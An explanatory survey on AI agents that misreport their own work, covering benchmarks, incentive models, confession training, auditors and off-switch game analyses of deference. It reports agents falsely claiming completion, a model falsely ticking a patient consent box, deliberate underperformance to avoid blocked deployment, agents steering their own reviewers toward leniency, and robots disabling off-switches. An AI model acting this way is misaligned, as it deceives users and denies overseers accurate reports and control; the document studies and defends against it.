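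*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* describes another benchmark that scores whether search agents correctly judge when they have enough evidence. The benchmark revealed weaknesses that final-answer scores had not shown.

An agent can wrongly treat a question as fully answered, which is illusory completion, without overclaiming, which means misreporting its own work. A search agent that replies "Drake" with one condition unchecked is mistaken about how far it got, but it has said nothing false about what it did. If it adds that it verified every condition, it is overclaiming, because its transcript shows that it did not. This holds even if the agent believes what it writes, since overclaiming is defined without regard to motive.

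### Showing an agent what it hasn't checked

If agents stop early because they lose track of the conditions, a running list should help. Ko and colleagues tested this with *LiveLedger*, which updates the evidence entries after every search and shows them to the agent before it decides what to do next. *LiveLedger* leaves out the belief entries because the agent hasn't yet reacted to the new evidence.

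| Agent | Correct answers | With LiveLedger | Underverified answers | With LiveLedger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct, 120-billion-parameter model | 39.1% | 50.7% | 76.3% | 49.8% |
| ReAct, 20-billion-parameter model | 36.3% | 41.4% | 62.8% | 57.7% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% | 58.9% | 52.1% | 51.4% |

ReAct, a standard method in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools, improved with the larger model. Premature exits fell from 60% to about a third, and the agent needed fewer steps. This supports the view that many of its unchecked conditions were honest oversights, because an agent that already knew about the gap would have learned nothing from the list.

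But part of the benefit may come from searching more. When the researchers instead forced the same agent to continue for about 27 more steps, underverified answers fell to 52.9%, almost as low as with LiveLedger. Accuracy rose only to 41.3%, however. The extra searching mostly confirmed answers that were already right, whereas LiveLedger led the agent to drop bad candidates and try others.

Tongyi DeepResearch and the smaller ReAct agent both received lists from a 20-billion-parameter model, which may have made more mistakes than the larger one. The list barely helped Tongyi DeepResearch, which still left a condition unsupported in half of its answers, and the ReAct agent made more bare assertions with the list than without it. So an agent can have a list of its open conditions and still answer as though they had been checked.

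### False completion claims in healthcare, robotics and research

Agents in quite different settings also claim to have finished when they haven't. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases, based on real ones, in which an agent helps a patient get care, for instance by finding out which insurer pays for a walker and ordering it. The agents missed at least one required outcome in 1,053 of 1,974 runs. In 71% of these failures, the agent ended the case itself with work still open, and only about a fifth reached the limit of 150 actions.

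Reviewers who did not know the results read the agents' closing summaries. Of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from runs that had not reached every required outcome. Claude Opus 5's claims of completion were right 88% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5's were right 30%. The first two reviewers agreed only moderately on how to label the summaries, so small differences between models mean little. Many of the false claims could be honest errors, because the agents had to discover what a case required and never saw the list of outcomes.

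One false statement in these tests, made on a patient's consent form, is harder to excuse. The patient wanted a mobility scooter and had to sign a form with a box confirming that he had reviewed when his consent would end and how to revoke it. Claude Opus 5 ticked the box without asking him about either. All 16 runs that reached the required outcomes in this case contained a false authorization on that form. The closing summary could correctly report that the patient had his scooter, even though the agent had sent a clinic a form claiming work it never did.

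In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in agents that control simulated robot arms. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra on 30 tasks, such as building a toy house from a picture. About a quarter of the agents' completion claims were false (26.0% for Claude Code and 21.8% for Codex). The agents also claimed success in most of their failed attempts (82.1% for Claude Code and 70.9% for Codex). For Claude Code, this works out to about 30 failures in every 100 attempts, about 25 of which the agent reported as completed.

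The agents had often already received images showing that they had failed. Bai and colleagues gave the final images to a fresh copy of a model, which recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the fresh copy was the same model that had made the claims. The agents had usually declared success without looking again. Adding automatic checks on whether each grasp and placement had worked reduced false claims only modestly, because a robot can carry out every movement correctly and still fail the task.

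Unfinished research can be hard to identify because there may be no agreed test of when research is finished. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes two case studies in which agents had six days to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The papers' human authors rejected both attempts. One recurring fault was poor judgment of what makes research publishable, which suggests that the agents misjudged the standard they had to meet.

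### What developers measure before release

AI companies test for some of this themselves and publish the results in *system cards*, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include a score for false completion claims, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

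These measurements are too different to use for comparing companies. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and found about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol. That total combines different kinds of misbehaviour, so it doesn't measure how often Astra misreports its work. OpenAI also warns that the model's awareness of being tested limits what its alignment evaluations can show.

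Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often follows instructions to lie. The agents in OverclaimBench were not told to assert anything, so a model could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

According to Digital Applied (2026), an online guide to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench's file reviews, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. Both figures can be right because the tasks and scoring differ, but a company that wants to know how Fable 5 will report on 40 contracts would learn more from the OverclaimBench result.

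## Why reports mislead and how training and checking can correct them

The contract agent could report 31 files as easily as 40. Which number it reports depends partly on its training. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the model becomes more likely to do what scored well. If the grader can't tell a complete review from one that only sounds complete, both will score well.

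### When honesty pays

Suppose an agent has left files unread and must now write its report. The grader gives 0.5 for admitting the gap. A false claim of a complete review earns 1 if the grader misses it and −p if the grader detects it, which happens with probability q. On average, the false claim is worth

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−p) = 1 − q(1 + p)

Honesty pays when 0.5 is more than this, which means

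q > 0.5 / (1 + p)

The grader has to catch more than half of all false claims when there is no penalty (p = 0), more than a quarter when the penalty is 1, and more than a tenth when it is 4.

The reward for an admission matters too. If the grader treats an admission as a failure and gives it 0, then without a penalty for false claims, no detection rate is high enough to make admitting the better choice. If it gives 0.8, catching just over a fifth of false claims is enough. But a generous reward can also make agents lazy. Suppose finishing the review earns 1, but the work reduces the agent's reward by 0.3, perhaps through a charge for tokens. Finishing is then worth 0.7, so an agent that can earn 0.8 by admitting it didn't finish will stop early.

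Agents can also omit the gap from their reports. If the grader penalises only explicit false claims, a report that doesn't mention the nine unread files still earns a score of 1. Training with this grader would teach agents to replace false claims with omissions.

In some training tasks, the grader has no chance of detecting a false report. *EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task, built by an AI agent, in which a model had to deliver audio clips. In two attempts, the model tried to deliver them before it had permission, and the tool refused. The model apologised for the error in one attempt and falsely claimed in the other that it had delivered the clips. Both attempts later succeeded, and both earned full reward because the grading program checked only the final state.

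Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a similar condition by training small models. In one task, the model judged whether a Python function had a bug. It could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can check, or it could answer "correct", which no test can confirm. The reward paid for every "correct", true or not. Honesty about buggy functions should then survive if

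success rate × pay for a valid counterexample > pay for "correct"

One model's counterexamples were valid 73.5% of the time, so the reward for a valid one had to be more than 1.36 times the reward for the unchecked answer. The researchers tested seven combinations of model and task, including logic puzzles and school maths. Whenever the reward for a valid counterexample was high enough, the model still gave honest answers at the end of training on more than 20% of the items where bluffing was rewarded.

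Runs slightly below the threshold could recover, because practice made the checkable answers more reliable. In four such runs on logic puzzles, honesty fell and then climbed back to between 68% and 85%. In four others, the researchers rewarded the honest answer at random, at the same initial average rate, so improvement did not increase the reward, and honesty collapsed in all four. Too large a reward also made reports inaccurate. When the left side of the condition was three times the right, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

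These models judged programs and puzzles rather than reporting on their own work, so the experiment supports the incentive model but does not show how much real overclaiming incentives explain.

### Why agents overclaim

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt blames misleading reports mainly on the way graders score tasks that are hard to check. He worked mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large projects. The models tended to skip the trickier parts, especially where it was hard to tell whether the work was complete, and then present the project as finished, sometimes with rows of tick marks. Greenblatt calls this *apparent-success-seeking*. He suspects it comes from a mix of habits that scored well in training, and doubts the models are deliberately sabotaging the work. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI similarly attributed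 false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that a model could also learn to misreport its work without ever fooling a grader. If the training tasks were so easy that the model always did the work it reported, every reward for doing the work would also have rewarded claiming to have done it. A model that had learned only to claim completion would look faultless until it met a task that took much more work, such as reading 240 proofs.

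The agent may also have lost track. After several hundred tool calls, it may wrongly believe that it has read everything.

One way to test this is to ask the agent. When Greenblatt asked a model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. The model could therefore work out the truth from the information it had, although it may not have done so until he asked. A proper test would also put the question to agents that had finished, because a model that always apologizes would otherwise seem to know its own gaps.

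An agent that has lost count should err in both directions, sometimes reporting a gap that doesn't exist. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with records of their work. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion. Another 21 reports admitted partial completion or failure, and none of these conflicted with the records. This suggests that losing count doesn't fully explain the errors, though the sample is small. An agent that assumes it has finished unless something reminds it otherwise would make the same one-sided errors.

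Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment shows that a model can give false answers for reward without losing the information it needs for true ones. After the model's honesty had fallen sharply on one set of logic puzzles, they could still read the right answer from its internal activity, using a probe they had fitted before training. The search agent, by contrast, probably had lost track of some conditions, because it left fewer unchecked when it saw a running list of them.

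Researchers would need training records to tell whether the graders were fooled or the tasks were too easy. If the graders were fooled, the records would contain many false claims that scored highly. If the tasks were too easy, the records would contain hardly any false claims, and the problem would first appear on harder work after training. Fooled graders need to see the transcript, while a model that has met only easy tasks needs practice on tasks it can't finish, with a reward for admitting that it didn't finish them.

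OpenAI tried the second remedy on o3 by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions. Smyth and colleagues found that 93.6% of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading. The training may still have helped, since the researchers had no version of these models without it for comparison. It may also not carry over well to tedious tasks, which the agent could finish but partly skips to save effort.

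### Rewarding a separate confession

In confession training, a system message asks the model, after it has answered, for a second output called a confession. In it, the model states what a good answer should have achieved, whether its answer achieved it, and any uncertainties or judgement calls. A judge model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward it got by cheating.

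The OpenAI researchers who developed the method argue that telling the truth is the easier way to earn the second reward. Suppose a model given a hard programming task has a 10% chance of writing a program that passes the tests honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating is then more likely to earn the first reward. In its confession, the model might fool the judge half of the time by denying that it cheated, but it should convince the judge more often by showing exactly how it cheated.

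In the incentive model, this raises the reward for an admission from 0.5 to nearly 1. If the judge accepts 95% of honest confessions and a detected lie gets no reward, honesty has a higher expected reward than lying as long as the judge catches more than 5% of lies.

The argument depends on failures being easier to prove than to deny. Unread files meet this condition because the agent can name them and a judge can check the transcript.

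Barak and colleagues tested the argument by training a model against a judge that was bad at counting words. One prompt asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences even when the real count was different, and the judge got worse at noticing failures as training went on. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The researchers attribute this to how easily the judge could confirm a failure once the confession had pointed it out.

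In a later analysis, they compared confessions before and after training on tests unlike the training tasks. When the model had behaved badly, training made it more likely to say that this had caused it to miss an objective, and less likely to say it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, because its confessions were already mostly right.

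Results on one test, which measured deliberate underperformance, seemed to get worse. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it was trying to stay below a score that would have blocked its deployment. A contract agent that did the same would admit leaving nine files unread but not say that it skipped them to save tokens.

Confessions were less reliable when the model had failed because it was confused. If the contract agent wrongly believes it compared every pair of clauses, it will say so even if it is honest. A judge can compare a confession with the record but can't see what the model believes, so in practice it rewards statements for being true rather than for being honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) warns that an agent trained on rewards for true answers may still be dishonest in situations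 unlike its training.

Barak and colleagues also concede that confessions, because of their rigid structure, may omit problems that nobody thought to ask about. If the company asks only whether the agent read every file, the agent can answer honestly without mentioning that it never compared them. Even an open question about omissions wouldn't reveal the levy, because the agent doesn't know about it.

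A confession doesn't correct the answer it accompanies. The agent can still tell the company that all 40 contracts are safe and then confess that it left nine unread, so the company needs to see the confession too. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confession training could also make the model worse at its ordinary tasks, because it changes the same weights the model uses for them. Its method puts the honest reporter in a separate add-on that stays inactive during the main task.

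### Training an agent to review its own search

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, trained search agents to notice what they had not yet found. During training, each question goes through these steps:

1. The model reasons, searches and gives an answer.
2. The same model reviews the record of the search in a separate context. It lists the essential conditions in the question, checks which ones the evidence has settled, and gives a verdict of COMPLETE or INCOMPLETE.
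3. If the verdict is INCOMPLETE, the model receives the review as a message from the user, continues searching and revises its answer.
4. The process repeats until the verdict is COMPLETE or the model has used 32 turns.

The reward for a review depends on what happens to the answer:

| Answer before the review | Answer afterwards | Reward for the review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | 1.0 |
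| Right | Right | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −2.0 |

Correcting a mistake earns no more than being right from the start, because otherwise the model could gain by giving a wrong answer first and then fixing it. The total reward for a question with n reviews is

reward for the final answer × 0.8<sup>n−1</sup> + 0.5 × reward for the review

If a right final answer scores 1, a model that is right at its first review earns 1.5. One that starts with a wrong answer, corrects it after the first review and passes the second earns 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. The discount encourages the model to search thoroughly before the first review instead of relying on the review to find gaps. When Lee and colleagues trained a model with reviews but without the discount or the review reward, its performance peaked midway through training and then fell sharply.

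The trained seven-billion-parameter model averaged 0.429 across ten sets of questions, 24.3% higher than the best competing method's 0.345. The gain was only 3.9% on questions that need a single fact, but 35.9% on questions that combine several. By the end of training, the model also made more than twice as many different searches as the version trained with reviews alone. It still did poorly on the hardest questions, getting only about 10% right on one set.

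The method rewards better answers but not truthful disclosure. A model that never finds the right answer receives −0.05 whether it wrongly declares its search COMPLETE or correctly declares it INCOMPLETE. The trained model also runs without the review step, so users never see a verdict on whether the search was complete. The agent leaves fewer gaps but is no more likely to disclose the ones that remain.

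To reward disclosure, a grader has to compare the report with what happened. Ghosh (2026) built a training task that makes this comparison in *Signed RL Environments*. The agent writes a small program for sorting version numbers and reports the result of its last test run. One of the 17 tests relies on faulty data, so every correct program fails it and the true report is "failed". Software outside the agent's reach records every command and its result, and the grader checks the report against that record.

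The full reward requires a correct program, unaltered tests and a true report. An agent with an incorrect program therefore earns 0 whether its report is true or false. But the grader also scores each requirement separately, so a developer can choose to reward an honest report of failed work.

### Checking reports against the record

A company that can't retrain its agent can still check the agent's reports. Yang and colleagues, who found the misreporting in everyday programming, built FaithDetector to automate this. It uses GPT-6 Astra to break a report into claims and compare each one with the transcript, guided by a list of the ways earlier reports had gone wrong.

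In a test on 2,356 claims, FaithDetector flagged 87% of the false or unsupported ones, and 91% of its flags were correct. When the researchers simply prompted the same model to find such claims, it flagged 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were correct. One agent reported building a list with infinite scrolling, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged this error, which the model had missed with the simple prompt.

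FaithDetector starts from the claims in a report, so it misses the omission if the report describes 31 contracts accurately and never mentions the other nine. A program can find those nine by comparing the company's list of files with the files the agent opened. The list must be fixed in advance because, as *ClaimReceipt* (2026) points out, omissions are visible only against such a set. The record of opened files also has to come from outside the agent. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains that a log written only by the agent can look the same whether or not the agent left an action out. An independent gateway that every action must pass through would record the omitted action.

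Other systems don't accept a claim of completion until a verifier has approved it. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives each requirement a status of pending, verified or invalidated, and only the verifier can change that status. The system therefore always has a list of unconfirmed requirements, which it could copy into its report.

*Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how an auditor affects an agent that operates a phone. When the agent claims to have finished, a separate model call compares the task with the current screen, the last screen from every other app the agent used, and a record of any repeated steps. If it rejects the claim, the agent receives the reason and continues. Over three trials of 116 tasks, the auditor rejected 61 claims. The agent then completed 40 of those tasks and reported failure on the other 21.

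The share of false completion claims fell from 8.0% (9 of 112) without the auditor to 5.4% (16 of 299) with it. The improvement could be due to chance, because the numbers are small and the researchers ran only one trial without the auditor.

An auditor can misjudge a task when it sees only part of the result. In an early version of the system, an agent told to hide every listing marked "Sold" hid one of six and claimed to have finished. The auditor approved because the other five were further down the page. In another run, the agent completed a similar task correctly, but the auditor rejected it three times because no single screen showed all the items. A record of the repeated steps solved the first problem. Ying and colleagues also found that the system had reported two tasks as done after their audits timed out. It now reports such tasks as unverified.

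If developers trained an agent with an auditor that sends it back to work without any penalty, the agent could learn to claim completion early and let the auditor find the gaps. A discount for repeated reviews, like the one Lee and colleagues used, would discourage this.

Agents can also persuade a reviewer to approve poor work. Greenblatt required his agents to complete a checklist and confirm that they had done so before they could stop, and sometimes they confirmed it falsely. Separate AI reviewers helped, but persuasive write-ups misled some of them, and they often missed cheating unless he told them what kind to look for. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to more lenient reviews, so the user or the surrounding software should choose the reviewer and write its instructions.

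The auditor in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) avoids some of this by never seeing the working agent's transcript or reasoning. It inspects the files, programs or screens and labels the task complete, incomplete or blocked. This works well when the task should change something, but the auditor can't tell from a contract file whether the agent read it, because reading doesn't change the contract.

The methods therefore reach different omissions in the contract case:

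| What the agent left out | Honest self-report | Account built from the transcript | Auditor that inspects the files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It never opened nine files | Yes, if the agent kept track | Yes, with the list of 40 files | No |
| It never compared the two exclusivity clauses | Yes, if the agent realises this and the question covers it | Sometimes, because the transcript may not show what the agent compared | Yes, if the auditor compares the clauses itself |
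| It reported saving a summary but never did | Not if the agent believes it saved the file | Yes, if the transcript shows the failed or missing save | Yes |
| It has never heard of the levy | No | No | Only if the auditor knows about the levy |

In the last row, a second copy of the same model would probably not help as an auditor. A local tax lawyer, or a model with access to the new law, could recognise the danger in file 12 without knowing how the agent did its review.

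## When to report an omission and when to defer to a human

A full list of omissions would be too long to be useful, so an agent needs a test for which ones to report. The contract agent alone left at least 315 pairs of files uncompared.

An omission is worth reporting if the report could improve what the recipient does by enough to justify the time spent reading it. At the earlier odds, one contract in a thousand contains a €1 million penalty, so the nine unread files carry an expected loss of €9,000. If a lawyer charges €200 a file and would catch any penalty, the company gains €7,200 on average by having them read. Reading the agent's report that it skipped them takes a few seconds. If the nine files were exact copies of ones the agent had already read, the same report would be worth almost nothing.

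This is the value-of-computation formula, except that the agent does the thinking and someone else makes the choice. The value of a report therefore depends on what the recipient would assume without it. A company learns little from an admission if it already expects the agent to skip files, but a lot if it takes silence to mean a complete review. In OverclaimBench, that assumption would usually have been wrong, because most reports that mentioned no unread files came from incomplete reviews. A report can also do harm if the recipient overreacts, for example if a manager treats nine unread files as nine bad ones and abandons a good deal.

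A standard warning such as "there may be issues I did not consider" fails the test because the company can't use it to decide which reviews need a lawyer.

Sometimes the agent should go further and leave the decision to a human. The same calculation applies, because deferring is one more computation the agent can choose, and its benefit has to be weighed against the person's time it takes.

### The off-switch game

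Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out what this computation is worth. They wanted to know whether a robot would let a person switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable the switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In their game, the robot instead wants whatever is good for the human, but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The human knows U and the robot doesn't. The robot has three options:

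- It can act at once, which is worth E[U] on average.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, and the human then either allows it or switches the robot off.

A perfectly rational human allows the action if U is positive and blocks it if U is negative, so asking yields U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones. Its average value is E[max(U, 0)]. Because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, this average can't be lower than the average value of acting or of stopping. Asking is strictly better than both whenever the robot is uncertain whether U is positive or negative.

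Suppose U is +10 with probability 60% and −8 with probability 40%. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. Asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The difference of 3.2 is the average loss that the human prevents.

The result also holds for a very confident agent, but the gain is tiny. If the action is good with probability 99%, acting is worth 9.82 and asking is worth 9.90, so asking gains only 0.08, which would hardly justify interrupting anyone.

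Asking helps because the human's answer depends on U. If the human pressed the switch at random, asking would amount to choosing randomly between acting and stopping, and the robot would do at least as well by choosing the better option itself.

### Human error and the cost of asking

Real people make mistakes, and their time isn't free. Suppose the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, and that asking costs c. The human then allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e:

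value of asking = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 8 − c = 6 − 9.2e − c

If asking lowers the payoff by 1 and the human is wrong 30% of the time, asking is worth 2.24 and acting at once is worth 2.8, so the agent should act. With the same reduction, asking is better only if the human is wrong less than about 24% of the time.

Now suppose the agent reports what it did not examine, and the report lowers the human's error rate to 10%. Asking is then worth 4.08. The report is worth 1.28, because without it the agent would have acted and received 2.8. If the time needed to read the report reduced the value of asking by more than 1.28, the agent would do better not to send it.

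The agent could also think for longer and then decide by itself. If the extra thinking takes away 0.5 in value and leaves the agent with a 25% chance of error, the expected value is 6 − 2.3 − 0.5 = 3.2.

| Option | Chance of a wrong decision | Cost | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | | 0 | 0 |
| Ask without a report | 30% | 1 | 2.24 |
| Act at once | | 0 | 2.80 |
| Think longer, then decide | 25% | 0.5 | 3.20 |
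| Ask and report what was not examined | 10% | 1 | 4.08 |

In this example, an agent should ask a human if it can describe the gaps in its deliberation, and think longer if it can't. The drop in the error rate from 30% to 10% is an assumption. To find the real figure, researchers would have to show people the same proposals with and without a report of the gaps. The report also has to be true, since a false claim of a complete review could raise the error rate.

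The ranking changes if the damage is severe and permanent. With a possible loss of 80 instead of 8, acting at once is worth −26, thinking longer −4, and asking without a report −6.4. Asking with a report is still worth 1.2. If nobody competent is available to ask, the agent should do nothing.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let the human be more reliable about good actions than about bad ones, or the reverse. The agent's best choice then depends on five quantities: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case. (One term in their printed theorem has the chance of a correct decision where the proof has the chance of a mistake. The proof is right.)

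Separating the two kinds of error matters because people who approve requests all day may stop looking at them. A manager who approves everything never blocks a good action or stops a bad one, so the agent gets no supervision. Asking this manager is worth 2.8, the same as acting, minus the penalty for asking. A manager who approves 95% of good actions and 70% of bad ones is only slightly better. With a penalty of 1, asking this second manager is worth 2.46, which is still less than acting.

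Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered humans who make mistakes, most of them when little is at stake. One of their examples is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a good estimate of what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. They conclude that designers should make an agent's uncertainty accurate instead of as large as possible, because an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one asks so often that it is of little use.

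### Doubt about what people want and doubt about unfinished reasoning

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows the value of the action. This is reasonable when the agent is unsure what the human wants. If a supplier offers faster delivery at a higher price, the manager may know at once whether the company would accept, and the agent can find out with a one-line question.

When an agent is unsure because it hasn't finished reasoning, deferring to a manager may not help. Suppose the agent hasn't worked out whether the exclusivity clauses in two contracts conflict. The answer doesn't depend on what the manager wants, and the manager may have read neither clause, while the agent has both and has done part of the analysis. If asked to approve or reject the contracts at this point, the manager may be more likely to make a mistake than the agent would be after another minute of thought.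 In such cases the agent should usually keep thinking or send the question to a lawyer, with its partial analysis attached.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the human and the AI each know something the other doesn't. In its example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has obtained code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and blocking the code is worth 0.

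| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best reply is to allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on version 1.0. This is worth (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 on average. The assistant does better if it asks only about the newer code and runs the older code without asking, since the worst outcome of running the older code is a harmless failure. This is worth (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 on average. So the assistant shouldn't always defer, even to a perfectly rational user who has private information.

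But if the assistant can tell the user which version the code is for, the user will allow the code only when it matches. Asking is then worth (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, which makes full deference the best policy.

Garber and colleagues proved in general that if one side, human or AI, knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make every decision without loss, even if neither knows the full situation. The same is true of a side that receives everything the other has observed. Partial reports never lower the value of the best joint policy, but in some games a limited message makes it best for the AI to defer less often than it would with no message.

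### The objection that deference runs out

The robot in the off-switch game defers because it can learn something from the human's answer. Once it has learned everything it can about what people want, it no longer has a reason to defer. It may also foresee this and avoid being switched off now, so that it can finish learning and act later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged part of the problem. Their result assumes the human's decision is the robot's only source of information, and a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

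Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute between the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell leads, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). CHAI proposed building AI that is uncertain about human preferences, and MIRI objected that such an AI would eventually stop deferring to humans. The article gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure only about the colour, so it would not reconsider if humans objected to the paperclips themselves.

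Defenders reply that an agent that has correctly learned what people want does no harm by acting on it. The harm comes from learning the wrong thing, which happens if the truth was never among the possibilities the agent started with. They therefore blame the starting assumptions, not the idea of deferring under uncertainty. This diagnosis is fair, but it gives up much of what made deference attractive. People wanted an off switch to protect against design mistakes, and a mistake in the starting assumptions is one of the most likely. Another reply is that an agent may have much left to learn for a long time, so its uncertainty could still be useful in the meantime.

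An agent with limited time will rarely reach that point, but it can lose its doubts about a single question. Suppose it finishes its analysis and wrongly becomes certain that the action is worth +10. If the human errs 10% of the time and asking carries a penalty of 1, the agent estimates that asking is worth 8 and acting is worth 10, so it acts without asking and loses 8.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, studied when agents should defer to a human whose tastes they learn from a list of choices. If the human sometimes errs, an agent with no uncertainty never does best by deferring. If communication carries a penalty, such an agent doesn't defer even to a perfectly rational human. In 1,000 simulations, each agent saw 30 noisy choices before it decided. Agents that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, even when they used rough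 approximations of it, while an agent that used only its single best estimate never deferred.

The contract agent has no doubts about the levy, so a company can't leave every decision about when to defer to the agent's own doubts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that people make decisions at defined points in a task, since they can't approve every action in a long one. How closely people check should depend on how risky, sensitive and reversible the action is. Developers can relax the checks as an agent builds a reliable record. For example, a company could require a lawyer to approve any contract in a country that has changed its tax law this year, even if the agent sees no problem.

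### Chow's rule

In statistics, a program that can decline to answer has a *reject option*. In 1970, C. K. Chow published the standard rule for using it. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one, and c for declining. If the program's best answer is right with probability p, the average penalty for giving it is 1 − p. The program should therefore decline if p is no higher than 1 − c.

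Say a wrong verdict on a contract costs €10,000 and handing the contract to a lawyer costs €2,000. Then c is 0.2, and the agent should answer only if it is more than 80% sure. At 70%, its own answer would cost €3,000 on average.

To apply *Chow's rule* with c = 0.2, a program only needs to know whether its probability of being right is above 80%. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, it doesn't need to know whether that probability is 88% or 96%. But errors in the estimate around the threshold are expensive. An agent that reports 85% when it is right only 70% of the time will answer these cases itself and lose, on average, €1,000 more on each than if it had handed it over. An agent that underrates itself, as GPT-5 did, hands over too many cases.

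The rule also assumes that the cost of declining is known, including the cost of any mistakes the helper makes. At c = 0.2, the urn agent and the clause agent should both decline, since each is 70% confident. But the lawyer can't predict the draw from the urn any better than the agent can, so handing over that question costs €2,000 for the lawyer plus €3,000 for the lawyer's expected errors. Handing over the clause question costs only €2,500 in total if the lawyer is wrong about clauses 5% of the time. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which c can differ from case to case. With c at 0.5 for the urn and 0.25 for the clauses, the urn agent should answer and the clause agent should hand over, even though they are equally confident.

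### Agents that learn when to ask

In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) treat uncertainty as a joint property of the agent and its helper. They define the *value of support* as the probability that help would materially improve the agent's answer. Their main measure is *missed support*, which is how often the agent works alone when help would have improved its answer. If help would have improved 20 answers and the agent worked alone on five of them, its missed-support error is 25%. They proved that an agent can keep this error below a chosen limit with the fewest requests for help by asking whenever the value of support exceeds a threshold.

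The agent doesn't know this value, so their algorithm estimates it as it goes:

1. The agent drafts an answer, and the algorithm scores how likely help is to improve it.
2. If the score is above the current threshold, the agent asks for help. If the score is below it, the agent still asks in a small random share of cases.
3. Whenever the agent has asked, the algorithm checks whether help improved the answer and adjusts the threshold and the scoring.

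The random requests are necessary because the agent can learn whether help would have mattered only by getting it. They also make it possible to guarantee that the missed-support error stays close to the limit over many cases, even if the scores are poor. Poor scores only make the agent ask more often than it needs to.

The researchers tested three models on medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and hard maths problems. They set the error limit to each model's error rate when it decided for itself when to ask for help, then compared how often it asked. Scores learned from the text of the request led the models to ask for help less often in all 12 combinations of model and task. Scores that used only the model's own confidence were unreliable, and sometimes led it to ask far more often than it would have by itself. The models used help well but were poor at judging when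 they needed it. The tests used simulated help, such as stored patient details, database queries or hints from a stronger model, so they leave out the delays and mistakes of real people.

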